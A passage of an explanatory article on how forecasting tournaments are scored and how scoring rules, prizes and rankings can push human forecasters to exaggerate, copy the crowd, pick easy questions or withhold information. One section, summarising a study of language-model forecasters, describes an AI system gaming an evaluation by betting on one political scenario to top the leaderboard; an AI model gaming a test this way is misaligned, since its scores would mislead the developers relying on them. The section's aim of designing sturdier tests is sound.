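After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the best-informed honest forecaster averaged 0.315, worse than the 0.237 averaged by a rival who had the same information but predicted failures too early. Taggart and colleagues then scored all the products over a fixed six months, counting those that had not yet failed as survivors. The honest forecaster now did better, averaging 0.232 to the rival's 0.275.

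### Do forecasters respond to it?

Sempere and Lawsen give one real example, a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They thought the crowd's early forecasts were far too high, which is broadly what the flawed average would reward. They compared these forecasts with two simple curves. One starts at 66% and falls as the time left shrinks. The other uses Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a first event from how long it has gone without happening. Prayut had been in office for 2,346 days, so the rule gives about a 7% chance that he would leave in the next 182 days.

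They don't think anyone inflated their forecasts on purpose. People whose habits happen to suit the scoring rule may rise in the rankings, and others may treat their scores as feedback and learn the wrong lesson.

One question is weak evidence about this. Prayut stayed in office, but an event with a 66% chance fails to happen about a third of the time. Laplace's rule also doesn't account for the news, and in October 2020 people were holding large protests in Bangkok to call for his resignation. The crowd may simply have taken the protests seriously, then lowered its forecast as he stayed in office.

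Hoga and Lehmann used much more data and found a more complicated pattern. They sorted questions that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024 into 775 about events with a fixed date, such as elections, and 798 about events that could happen early. When forecasters said 25%, fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and events that could happen early 17.1%. The gap remained when they compared forecasts by the same 202 people and balanced the topics. Miscalibration added about 0.011 to the half-scale Brier score on events that could happen early and 0.0023 on fixed-date events.

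Forecasts of this kind also run high on Metaculus, and the flawed average can't be the cause there because Metaculus fixes its weights in advance. High early forecasts on Good Judgment Open are therefore weak evidence that its scoring rule inflated them.

Hoga and Lehmann attribute this to impatience. Metaculus awards points when a question resolves, so an early "yes" earns points sooner than a "no". A forecaster who values early points more will give extra weight to "yes", with the same effect as if the site had weighted that outcome more heavily. Sempere and Lawsen found a forecaster in the top 1% of CSET-Foretell, a predecessor of the RAND site, who reasoned this way. On a question about antitrust suits against technology companies, the forecaster wrote that "yes" would bring a lot of points, while "no" would probably come only after five years, when they would no longer care.

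But impatience would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. Hoga and Lehmann estimate that forecasters gave a probability of about 79% to events that happen 70% of the time, if those events could happen early. In their two-period model, impatience would explain this only if forecasters valued early points at least 61% more than later ones. Half of the forecasts in their data covered periods shorter than 118 days.

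Their argument against an ordinary bias is that forecasts were too low on a small set of questions that asked whether the event would *not* happen. This rules out a general preference for saying "yes", but not a tendency to overestimate the chance of change, which would raise forecasts under one wording and lower them under the other.

### Extremizing in ACE

The ACE average did have the flaw, according to Good Judgment. The company told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem to IARPA during the tournament, but that other participants voted not to correct it.

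This casts some doubt on one of ACE's best-known techniques. The Good Judgment Project combined its volunteers' forecasts and then extremized the result, for example by moving 70% to 85% and 30% to 15%. The usual justification is that people who each hold different pieces of the evidence are too cautious on average. Sempere and Lawsen worry that researchers who tuned their algorithms to the ACE score may also have learned to exploit its flaw. In their example, an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question and no chance afterwards. Raising the first-half forecast from 60% to 75% improves the expected half-scale score from 0.168 to 0.150.

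They give several reasons for thinking the effect was limited. In their examples, the flaw accounts for at most 10% to 20% of the score, and less where the forecast declines gradually. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters' median forecast was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team, so the project would have won anyway. The company also credits its success to choosing good forecasters, training them, putting them in teams and using its algorithms.

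These reasons support the project's victory better than they support extremizing, because the project could have won by a wide margin even if the flaw had exaggerated the best amount of extremizing. A stronger reason to trust extremizing is that it lowers every forecast below 50%, while the flaw rewards higher forecasts on questions that can close early with "yes". If the event in the last example had a 30% chance instead of 60%, moving the forecast to 15% would worsen the expected score from 0.179 to 0.225. With fixed weights, the same move would worsen the score by only 0.011. Where low probabilities were common, the flaw would have made extremizing look worse than it was. The flaw's overall effect depends on the mix of questions, and rescoring the ACE forecasts with fixed weights would show how large it was.

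BenRoesch, one of the developers of Cultivate's platform, reported that simple extremizing later improved the Brier score of the crowd's forecast there, even when forecasters could already see that forecast. This doesn't settle the question, because the scores he compared may have been averages over open days, which would give them the same flaw as ACE's.

The developer, replying to Sempere and Lawsen's earlier post *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (2020), discussed prizes, information sharing and the choice of questions, but not early closing. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that its superforecasters use an in-house platform with a proper scoring rule. Neither company appears to have announced a change on Good Judgment Open, where Good Judgment looks for new superforecasters among the top 2% of forecasters.

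## Prizes and ranks

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. But many forecasters mainly want to finish ahead of other people, for example to win a cash prize for the top three or a place in the top 2% on Good Judgment Open, and an honest forecast may not give them the best chance of doing so.

Suppose a single question decides a prize between two forecasters who both believe the event has a 60% chance. If both report 60%, they tie, and a coin toss gives each a 50% chance of the prize. If one reports 61% and the other stays at 60%, the higher report gets the better Brier score whenever the event happens, so it has a 60% chance of winning. Any report above 60% has the same chance, because the prize doesn't depend on the margin. Reporting 100% would worsen the expected half-scale score by 0.16 compared with reporting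 60%, but the chance of winning would still be 60%.

If the rival reasons the same way, each has a motive to report a higher probability than the other until both report 100%, even though both believe the probability is 60%. Neither can then gain by changing, since a lower report wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they both think has a 40% chance.

If five contestants all believe an event has a 60% chance of happening, one stable result is that three report 100% and two report 0%. Each then has a one-in-five chance of winning. Anyone who switched to an honest 60% would have no chance, because someone who reported 100% or 0% would always score better.

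The average of those five reports is still 60%, so exaggeration by individuals doesn't necessarily make the crowd's forecast less accurate. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, compared the average of strategic forecasts with the average of honest ones from the same people. In their model, where a prize goes to the closest estimate of a quantity, the strategic average was more accurate. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, reply that honest reports can be put to good use by combining them with better methods than a simple average.

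### Forecasters who care about both accuracy and rank

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled two forecasters who care partly about their own proper score and partly about beating the other. They found that a forecaster with these motives, facing an honest rival, should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their true beliefs. They also analysed the case where the rival cares about winning too.

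For example, a forecaster who wants both to score well and to beat a rival might believe the probability is 60% and think the rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 70%. Within that range, each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of winning by one percentage point. The expected Brier penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so the first few points add very little to it. If winning is worth as much to the forecaster as an improvement of 0.1 in the half-scale score, the best report is 65%. If it is worth 0.2 or more, the best report is 70%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 50% has no reason to report anything else.

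This kind of exaggeration makes well-calibrated people look overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a reader who knows how the forecasters exaggerate can correct for the exaggeration and recover calibrated probabilities. This works only if different beliefs lead to different reports. If everyone who thinks an event is more than 50% likely reports 100%, the reader can't tell a belief of 60% from one of 90%.

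Some contestants reason this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won the 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He modelled the games and the other contestants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

### How often the best forecasters win

Even if everyone is honest, the winner of a large tournament may not be among the best forecasters. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments in which 300 contestants forecast 100 yes/no questions and were ranked by total squared error. The questions' true probabilities ran from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points. Each contestant had a fixed typical error, and on every question they reported the true probability plus or minus that error, at random. These errors were spread evenly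 from 0 to 30 percentage points across contestants.

In a match between two contestants, the one whose typical error was five points smaller had about a 75% chance of getting the better score, and one whose typical error was ten points smaller had about a 90% chance. Yet when all 300 competed, the winners most often came from around 100th place in true accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

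The most accurate contestants make almost the same forecasts and so get almost the same score, while the scores of less accurate contestants are more scattered, so the luckiest of them can win. Aldous illustrates this with 100 coin tosses. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and always scores 25 on the half scale. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random scores 26 on average, but beats the perfect forecaster if at least 56 of the 100 forecasts lean towards the actual result, which has a chance of about 14%. With 20 such contestants, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is 95%.

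A given contestant of this kind is less likely to beat the perfect forecaster when there are more questions. With 1,000 coin tosses instead of 100, the chance falls below 0.1%. The result also depends on some contestants being nearly perfect. When Aldous made the smallest typical error 15 points instead of zero, better forecasters were again more likely to win, though the winners still came from among the best forecasters less often than one might expect.

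The model's least realistic assumption is that contestants err independently. People who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction, which leaves less room for a lucky outlier. Aldous also acknowledges that the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters stayed accurate in later years, so the tournament evidently selected partly for skill. The project chose a group of top performers based on many questions, which is much safer than trusting a single winner.

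### How much distortion helps

If scores that vary widely win tournaments, an accurate forecaster may gain by making their own scores vary more. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contestant who knew the true probabilities and wanted to finish in the top three against 30 rivals. The tournament had five questions, each about a quantity rather than a yes/no event, and contestants submitted a bell-shaped curve over the possible values. The simulation used Metaculus's rule for continuous questions, a form of the log score that depends on the height of the curve at the true value. The rivals misjudged the centre and width of the curve.

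The perfectly informed contestant finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting honestly. Each of 31 equal contestants would have a 9.7% chance by luck alone, so perfect knowledge helped only a little across five questions. Distorting one forecast, by moving the curve's centre 50 units when the quantity's true standard deviation was about 20, raised the chance to 16.2%. Distorting two forecasts, by changing the curves' widths by 10 units and leaving their centres alone, raised it to 17.3%.

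Each figure comes from 5,000 simulated tournaments, which is enough to make the gain over honesty fairly convincing, but the difference between distorting one question and distorting two could easily be chance. Both figures are also the best results among many distortions that Sempere and Lawsen tried, and picking the best results tends to exaggerate them.

Distorting a single forecast helped much less with about ten questions than with five, because one lucky result makes up a smaller part of the total. But contestants can distort more than one forecast. In another simulation, with 100 contestants and 30 questions, a perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while contestants whose curves were centred in slightly the wrong place did so about 15% of the time.

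Sempere and Lawsen also simulated ten yes/no questions. Some skilled contestants randomly reported 0% or 100% on the question closest to 50%. If its true probability was 50%, this gamble was equally likely to improve their average half-scale Brier score by 0.025 or worsen it by 0.075. The contestants who gambled reached the top five most often. Honest contestants of the same skill did so least often, behind even unskilled contestants, some of whom got lucky.

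### When the leader should hedge

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that having many questions does not always make forecasters honest, though many people assume it does. In the counterexample, one well-informed forecaster competes against rivals who know nothing and say 50%. The informed forecaster is already likely to win, so the main danger is bad luck, and a more moderate forecast protects against it.

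Suppose there are ten questions and the informed forecaster is 90% sure of the answer to each. Reporting 90% beats a rival who says 50% if at least eight answers are right, which happens 93% of the time. Reporting 70% beats the rival if at least seven are right, which happens 99% of the time. The safer forecast worsens the expected half-scale Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13, but the prize doesn't depend on the expected score.

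With 100 questions, the honest forecaster has less than a one-in-a-million chance of not winning the tournament, so hedging can barely improve the chance of winning. Hedging would also barely reduce the leader's chance, so an organiser who wants accurate probabilities can't count on getting them from someone so far ahead.

Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will both report something close to their beliefs if each has a real chance of winning and is uncertain enough about the other's score. The upper bound on the distortion shrinks slowly, roughly halving when the number of questions increases sixteenfold. Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return with several good forecasters, because each then has to beat the luckiest of the others. They suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, since people who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most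 reason to misreport.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a single prize can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. A contestant can submit infinitely many different forecasts, but the contest has only finitely many ways to assign a winner to each set of outcomes, so some dishonest forecasts must do exactly as well as honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues propose awarding the prize by lottery, with better odds for better forecasters.

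The obvious method is to give each contestant a chance proportional to their score. This fails for the same reason that dividing by a base-rate score from the same sample can make a skill score improper: the total to divide by depends on the outcome. Their Event Lotteries Forecasting mechanism (ELF) adds and subtracts instead. With $n$ contestants and half-scale Brier scores, contestant $i$ wins a one-question contest with probability

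$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\overline{BS}_{\text{others}} - BS_i\right) ,$$

where $\overline{BS}_{\text{others}}$ is the average score of everyone else. The probabilities can't be negative and always add up to 1. A contestant's own report affects only the last term, so the report that maximises their chance of the prize is the one with the best expected Brier score. The idea of comparing each forecaster with the average of the others comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*.

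In the example with one rival and a shared belief of 60%, an honest forecaster has a 50% chance of winning under ELF. Reporting 100% would reduce that to 42%. With several questions, ELF averages each forecaster's chances across them, and honest reporting remains best even if the questions are related.

The drawback is that skill hardly changes a contestant's chance of winning in a large field. With $n$ contestants, no one's chance can exceed $2/n$, however many questions there are. Among 300 contestants, someone whose half-scale score is 0.05 better than the average of the others has a 0.35% chance of winning, compared with 0.33% for an average contestant.

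Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Forecasters still do best by reporting their true beliefs, provided that they treat the questions as unrelated.

But I-ELF needs too many questions to be practical. The number grows in proportion to $n^2 \log n$ according to lecture slides by Frongillo (2022), and to $n \log n$ according to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025). A rough calculation supports the smaller figure, but even then, in a field of 300, a forecaster whose half-scale score is 0.05 better than everyone else's would need about a million questions to have an even chance of winning the most lotteries. Ranking honest forecasters by total score needs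 a number of questions that grows only with $\log n$.

In 2021, Rafael Frongillo and colleagues proposed a compromise that matches this slower growth but makes forecasters only approximately honest. It also picks the winner at random, and a contestant's chance rises steeply as their total score improves. In the usual form of such a rule, this chance is proportional to $e^{-\eta B}$, where $B$ is the contestant's total half-scale Brier score and $\eta$ is a number the organiser chooses.

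Raising $\eta$ makes the best forecaster more likely to win, but it also gives contestants more reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes 60% and a large field of rivals says 50%. The forecaster's best report is 60.5% when $\eta = 0.1$ and 68.5% when $\eta = 1$. A contestant who leads a typical rival by 0.05 per question over 100 questions is 1.6 times as likely to win as that rival when $\eta = 0.1$, and 148 times as likely when $\eta = 1$.

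Srinivasan and colleagues know of no important competition that has used either kind of lottery, and think one reason is that organisers dislike leaving the winner to chance. Lotteries also work only if contestants care about the prize itself. Sempere and Lawsen point out that people who value the reputation of coming first will still distort their forecasts to get it. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous, though organisers might then have to offer more money.

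### Scoring against the best forecasters

Srinivasan and colleagues blame the noise in the outcomes. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a half-scale score of 0.88. Their mechanism, WOMAC ("wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), replaces the outcome with an estimate of the true probability. If that estimate is 4%, the same forecaster scores 0.0004.

WOMAC compares each forecast with the average forecast on the same question from the best of the other forecasters. It chooses those forecasters by how well they predicted the outcomes of the other questions. The score is the squared distance between the forecast and that average, and the forecaster with the lowest total wins. In practice, averaging roughly the best 5% of forecasters worked well.

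They tested this on data from 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions in the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest and 304 people who answered most of 58 questions in a tournament sponsored by IARPA. They scored people on random sets of questions and checked how well those scores predicted their squared error on ten other questions. In both datasets, WOMAC scores predicted it better than ordinary squared error did. An organiser could therefore use WOMAC to identify good forecasters from fewer questions.

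The evidence about honesty is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, honest reporting is stable if the organiser can score people against the true probabilities. They don't prove this for WOMAC, which uses only an estimate of those probabilities. A forecaster gets the best expected WOMAC score by reporting what they expect the top forecasters to say on average. If they have private information that an event is 90% likely but expect the top forecasters to say about 70%, they do best by reporting 70%.

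Srinivasan and colleagues argue that guessing what others will say is unlikely to be a problem, because WOMAC chooses the reference group by its accuracy on real outcomes. This protects the average from bad forecasters, but it doesn't help someone who knows something the best forecasters have missed, and tournaments are most useful when such people speak up.

### Metaculus's squared scores

Metaculus splits its prize money among many forecasters, not only the top finishers. Since March 2024, it has added up each forecaster's Peer scores, which compare their log scores with those of other forecasters. Each forecaster's share is proportional to the square of that total, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Metaculus calls this "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions.

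Squaring makes each extra point worth more to someone who already has a high total, so it rewards risk. Suppose a forecaster has $T$ points from other questions, and this question will add $x_1$ points if the event happens and $x_0$ if it doesn't. With belief $p$, the expected prize is proportional to

$$p\,(T+x_1)^2 + (1-p)(T+x_0)^2 ,$$

as long as both totals are positive and the forecaster is a small part of a large field. Setting the slope to zero shows that the best report $f$ satisfies

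$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{T+x_1}{T+x_0} .$$

The last fraction is close to 1 only if $T$ is large compared with what one question can add or subtract. The table shows the best report for someone who believes 60% when everyone else says 50%.

| Points from other questions | Best report | Gain in expected prize over honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 59% |
| 300 | 65% | 0.2% |
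| 1,000 | 61% | under 0.01% |

With only 100 points, the forecaster does best by forecasting the highest probability Metaculus allows and accepting a 40% chance of losing everything. The median Peer score on a yes/no question is +2, so at that rate it takes 50 questions to collect 100 points and 500 to collect 1,000. Metaculus's claim is therefore right for forecasters with a high total, but answering many questions doesn't guarantee one.

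The gamble is less attractive while the other results are unknown. If the forecaster expects 100 points from the other questions, with a standard deviation of 150, the best report is about 76%, and it raises the expected prize by only 1.6%. The gamble is most tempting at the end of a tournament, when forecasters with small totals know their standing.

Metaculus's earlier formula was worse. It made prizes proportional to the exponential of the total score, and since the score was a logarithm, each question in effect multiplied a forecaster's prize. Assuming natural logarithms, if everyone else said 50%, a forecaster who believed 60% would multiply their expected prize by at most 1.04 by reporting honestly, but by about 1.2 by reporting 99.9%. Adding more questions wouldn't have helped, because forecasters faced the same choice on each one.

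Metaculus has another rule that brings back a threshold. In tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, it doesn't pay prizes below \$50 and gives the money to higher-scoring forecasters instead. Someone on course for \$40 would receive nothing, so even a gamble with a one-in-three chance of \$60 would raise their average prize from zero to \$20.

### Questions that share an answer

Metaculus's claim also holds only if the questions are independent. If ten questions all depend on the same election, a forecaster with 1,000 points from other questions has the same incentive to gamble on those ten as someone with 100 points has on one. Metaculus gives less weight to questions it judges highly correlated.

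Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, illustrate the problem with a hidden coin toss. If the hidden coin lands heads, every later toss has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, every later toss has a one-third chance. One forecaster always says two thirds, another always says one third, and an honest one says 50%. They use the log score, but the same thing happens under the Brier score:

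| Forecast of heads | Expected score if the hidden coin is heads (half scale) | If it is tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| One half | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| One third | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score but almost never wins a long contest, because one of the other two will have guessed the hidden coin correctly. Adding tosses makes the honest forecaster even less likely to win. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can reliably identify the best forecaster if there is no limit on how closely related the questions can be, since a hundred copies of one question contain no more information than one.

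People have won contests by betting on a scenario. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest: "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". To estimate the chance of winning with a set of answers, the winner divided the probability that they would be accurate by the number of competitors with similar answers. The same rule explains why, of the five contestants who all believed 60%, three answered 100% and two answered 0%, which gave each of them a 20% chance of winning.

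Tests of AI forecasters can reward the same behaviour. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that must forecast political and economic events of 2025 as if the date were September 2024. An honest system would estimate each event's probability under a Republican and a Democratic president and average the two. A system that assumed one candidate would win would do badly half the time, but if that candidate won, it could beat the honest system on dozens of questions at once.

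This can happen unintentionally. If developers test many systems with different political leanings, the one whose leaning happened to match events will come top, and its score will overstate its ability. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current AI forecasters bet on scenarios. The language models they had studied were not very consistent from one question to the next, which would make it hard to stick to a single scenario.

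They recommend testing systems over several separate periods, changing the forecast date as well as the questions so that the same election isn't unknown in every test. A system that bets on the outcome of a 50-50 event in each of three periods has only a one-in-eight chance of being right every time. This protects well against one system gambling this way, but if eight systems each bet on a different combination of outcomes, one of them is certain to get all three right.

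## Relative scores and the choice of questions

Forecasters in open tournaments choose which questions to answer, so an average Brier score rewards them for picking easy ones, even if every forecast they enter is honest.

Suppose a forecaster averages 0.16 on the half scale and is considering a new question. Even if they forecast the event's true probability $q$, their expected score is $q(1-q)$, which equals 0.16 when $q$ is 20% or 80%. As Sempere and Lawsen prove, this forecaster can expect to improve their average only on questions with a true probability below 20% or above 80%. Errors add to the expected score, so for someone whose forecasts are ten points off, the limits are about 18% and 82%.

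If a forecaster averages 0.16, any forecast between 40% and 60% will worsen that average, whatever the outcome. Such a forecast is more than 40 percentage points from both 0% and 100%, so it scores more than $0.4^2 = 0.16$ even if it was on the right side of 50%. As the average improves, fewer questions can improve it further. A forecaster who averages 0.09 can expect to improve only by answering questions they put below 10% or above 90%, and any forecast between 30% and 70% is certain to worsen their average.

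Suppose two people both know the true probability of every event. One answers 50 questions at 10% and 50 at 40%, and averages a Brier score of 0.165. The other skips the 40% questions and averages 0.09. Organisers usually want help with the questions that the second person skipped. Sempere and Lawsen suggest making everyone answer every question, which would work, but few volunteers have time for hundreds of questions.

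### Three ways to compare with the crowd

A relative score subtracts the crowd's score on the same question and days from the forecaster's own, so negative numbers are good. If the crowd's forecast is $c$ and a forecaster honestly reports a belief of $p$, they expect a relative score on the half scale of

$$p(1-p) - \left[p(1-p) + (c-p)^2\right] = -(c-p)^2 .$$

The question's own uncertainty cancels out, leaving only the disagreement with the crowd.

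"The crowd's score" can mean the Brier score of the crowd's combined forecast, the mean of the other forecasters' scores, or a median, as on Good Judgment Open. Schuler and colleagues give the formula for that site's Accuracy Score. Each day, the site subtracts the median of everybody's full-scale Brier scores from the forecaster's score. It adds up these differences over the days when the forecaster had a forecast standing, then divides by the number of days the question was open.

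These versions score copying differently. Suppose three people forecast 10%, 20% and 60%, and a newcomer copies their mean of 30%. The table gives the newcomer's relative score on the half scale, with only the original three counted as the crowd.

| Compared with | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the crowd's mean forecast | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the three people's scores | −0.047 | −0.047 |
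| Median of the three people's scores | −0.150 | +0.050 |

The newcomer beats the average member of the crowd by the same amount either way. This follows from the convexity of the Brier score. Squared error bends upwards when plotted against the forecast, so the score of an average forecast is better than the average of the scores. For $n$ forecasts with mean $\bar f$,

$$\frac1n\sum_i (f_i-o)^2 = (\bar f-o)^2 + \frac1n\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2 .$$

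The last term is the variance of the forecasts, here 0.047. A forecaster who copies the mean forecast knows nothing about the question but still beats the average score by that amount, unless all the forecasts are the same. Sempere and Lawsen use convexity to prove that a forecaster should copy the mean rather than leave a question blank.

Their proof compares the copier with the mean of the others' scores, so it doesn't apply to the Accuracy Score, which uses the median. On a yes/no question with an odd number of forecasters, the median score is the score of the median forecast. Copying that forecast scores exactly zero, the same as not forecasting. Copying the mean forecast does better only if the mean is closer to the outcome than the median is.

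The median also protects against another trick that Sempere and Lawsen describe, using fake accounts to make bad forecasts. Suppose ten people all say 60% and the event happens, so each scores 0.16. If one of them adds ten fake accounts, five saying 0% and five saying 100%, the mean of the others' scores rises to 0.34, which gives the cheat a lead of 0.18. The median stays at 0.16, so the cheat gains no lead over it.

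### Metaculus's Peer score

Metaculus uses the log score in the same way. A forecaster's Peer score is 100 times the average difference between their log score and each other forecaster's. Higher scores are better, and the Peer scores on any question add up to zero.

An average forecast also gets a better log score than its members do on average, though the size of the advantage depends on the outcome. The newcomer who copies the average of 30% gets a Peer score of +27 if the event happens and +6 if it doesn't. But Metaculus publishes a median, weighted towards recent forecasts, and copying a median doesn't guarantee a gain. Copying the median of 20% in this example would earn −14 if the event happens and +19 if it doesn't.

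Forecasters who copy the median score well over many questions. Metaculus explains that its combined forecast, the Community Prediction, is less noisy and less biased than most of the forecasters who contribute to it, and updates more often. The Community Prediction's Peer score is therefore positive, while the average forecaster's is zero by definition.

Until late 2023, Metaculus ranked people by points, which rewarded beating chance as well as beating others. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, then among the site's top 50 forecasters, estimated that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the community median. They also found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the community prediction.

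They worry that copying makes the crowd slower to react to news. Someone who copies the crowd's forecast on hundreds of questions is unlikely to update them all, and the outdated copies keep the combined forecast near its old value. They are less worried about new users who start from the crowd's forecast and adjust it a little, because the adjustments may improve it and the users get a lot of practice.

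### Averages, totals and early entry

Relative scores remove the reward for choosing easy questions, but averaging them rewards choosing questions on which the crowd is badly wrong. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to have average relative scores of −0.05 or better. If those scores are on the full scale, which Cultivate's sites use, a forecaster averaging −0.05 can expect to improve that average only by answering questions on which they disagree with the crowd by more than 16 percentage points.

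Suppose the crowd's forecast is 5% and this forecaster knows that the event won't happen. A perfect forecast of 0% would earn a relative score of only −0.005 on the full scale, so answering would worsen their average. (Sempere and Lawsen give −0.00125, which is too small on either scale.) Sempere and Lawsen accept that skipping the question may be a sensible use of a good forecaster's time, but it is a problem for anyone who needs to know whether a risk is 5% or zero.

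Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them removes this problem, because any expected lead raises the expected total, but it also rewards answering more questions. A forecaster who leads the crowd by 0.05 on each of 20 questions has a total lead of 1. One who leads by 0.02 on each of 100 questions has a total lead of 2, and so ranks higher by total despite a smaller average lead. An organiser who wants the crowd's forecasts improved wherever possible may prefer the second forecaster, but someone hiring for a single hard question would probably want the first.

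The Accuracy Score applies the same logic to days. In Schuler and colleagues' example of a two-day question that resolves "yes", someone who forecasts 75% on both days scores −0.5 on the full scale, and someone who forecasts it only on the second day scores −0.25. For a forecast of 25%, the scores are +0.5 and +0.25. Anyone who expects to beat the median therefore has a reason to start on the first day, and anyone who expects to do worse has a reason not to forecast at all.

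Sempere and Lawsen also propose filling in the crowd's median wherever someone has made no forecast, then averaging ordinary Brier scores over all the questions. They suggest that this would penalise people for leaving a bad crowd forecast uncorrected, which the relative score doesn't do. But it would rank forecasters in the same order as adding up the differences between each person's scores and the crowd median's on the questions they answered. Each forecaster's total would be the crowd's total plus those differences, and the crowd's total is the same for everyone.

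### Coverage and hidden forecasts

Metaculus measures a forecaster's *coverage*, the share of a question's lifetime for which they had a forecast standing. In tournaments under its pre-2024 rules, it based each person's prize share on their average coverage multiplied by the exponential of their total relative score, which then compared forecasters with the median.

This discouraged late entry, but it also rewarded copying the crowd. A forecaster who copied the median on every question from the start had a total score of zero and full coverage, and so received $e^0 \times 1 = 1$ share. A forecaster who beat the crowd by a total of 0.5 but joined every question halfway through received $e^{0.5} \times 0.5 = 0.82$ shares.

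To prevent copying, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions. It can also give extra weight to coverage during this hidden period. If the period carries half the total weight, a copier who waits for the crowd's forecast to appear can get at most 50% coverage, however short the period is. If it carries all the weight, the copier gets no coverage. But other forecasters can't use the crowd's forecast then either.

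The current rules use total Peer scores and no longer multiply by coverage, but good forecasters who enter late still miss the points they would have earned earlier.

### What the choice of questions reveals

If forecasters mostly chose questions to protect their averages, people who answered few questions might look better than they were. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) examined whether people's choice of questions was related to their ability. They took a statistical model that estimates each person's ability from their forecasts and extended it to include which questions the person chose to answer.

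Good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones. Forecasters' choices also gave information about their ability beyond what their forecasts contained. Merkle and colleagues conclude that data on these choices can help identify good forecasters, and suggest that a model like theirs could give people new incentives to take part.

The link between ability and activity has several possible explanations. Able people may enjoy forecasting more, practice may make people better, or people who do badly may give up. An organiser can use the link to better estimate people's ability without knowing which explanation is right. Using it to award prizes is riskier, because people could then look skilled by answering more questions, which would weaken the link.

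### Keeping information to oneself

Relative scores give forecasters a reason not to help each other. Suppose someone posts a comment that improves every rival's half-scale score on a question by 0.05. The commenter's ordinary Brier score doesn't change, but if the site subtracts the mean of the others' scores, the commenter's relative score worsens by the full 0.05. Telling only one of 300 rivals would worsen it by less than 0.0002, so sharing within a small group has little effect on the sharer's score. Sempere and Lawsen expect some public-spirited forecasters to do this, and fear that those who share openly will fall in the rankings.

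As evidence, Sempere and Lawsen report that the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they answered, with a median of 9%. They think these rates would be higher without the incentive to stay silent.

The figures can't show that, because Sempere and Lawsen don't give comparable comment rates for ordinary users, or for the same people on a site without relative scores. Writing comments takes time, and someone who answers a thousand questions and comments on 9% of them has still written about ninety comments. The forecaster who commented on 60% still reached the top ten.

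More direct evidence comes from a forecaster in the top ten, who said they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that "it's better for me not to share". In a tournament on AI progress with a \$50,000 prize, the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant after a first round with little discussion.

Forecasters also have reasons to share their thinking. Other people may find mistakes in it, and keeping quiet doesn't hide everything. Good Judgment Open shows each person's probabilities, so a forecast of 100% from someone with a good record suggests that they know something, even if they leave the comment blank. Sempere and Lawsen describe both sites' communities as healthy and collaborative, and say that forecasters frown on people who pursue accuracy at others' expense.

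They also warn that people might spread false information, though they don't consider this urgent. Their examples come from PredictIt, a political betting market. In 2017 a supposed pollster called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before closing the day at 70. A political scientist who looked into the case thought the motive was probably trolling more than profit.

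One remedy is to pay a group for its joint accuracy. Another is to pay each person partly for their own Brier score and partly for the crowd's, which Sempere and Lawsen call a collaborative scoring rule. Forecasters would then gain by sharing information, but the organiser couldn't fix the total prize money in advance. The rule can also distort forecasts in a small crowd. Suppose one of five forecasters believes 70%, the other four will stay at 50%, and the two scores count equally. If the crowd's forecast is the mean of all five, the first forecaster does best by reporting 73%, because exaggerating moves the crowd's forecast closer to 70%.

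### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

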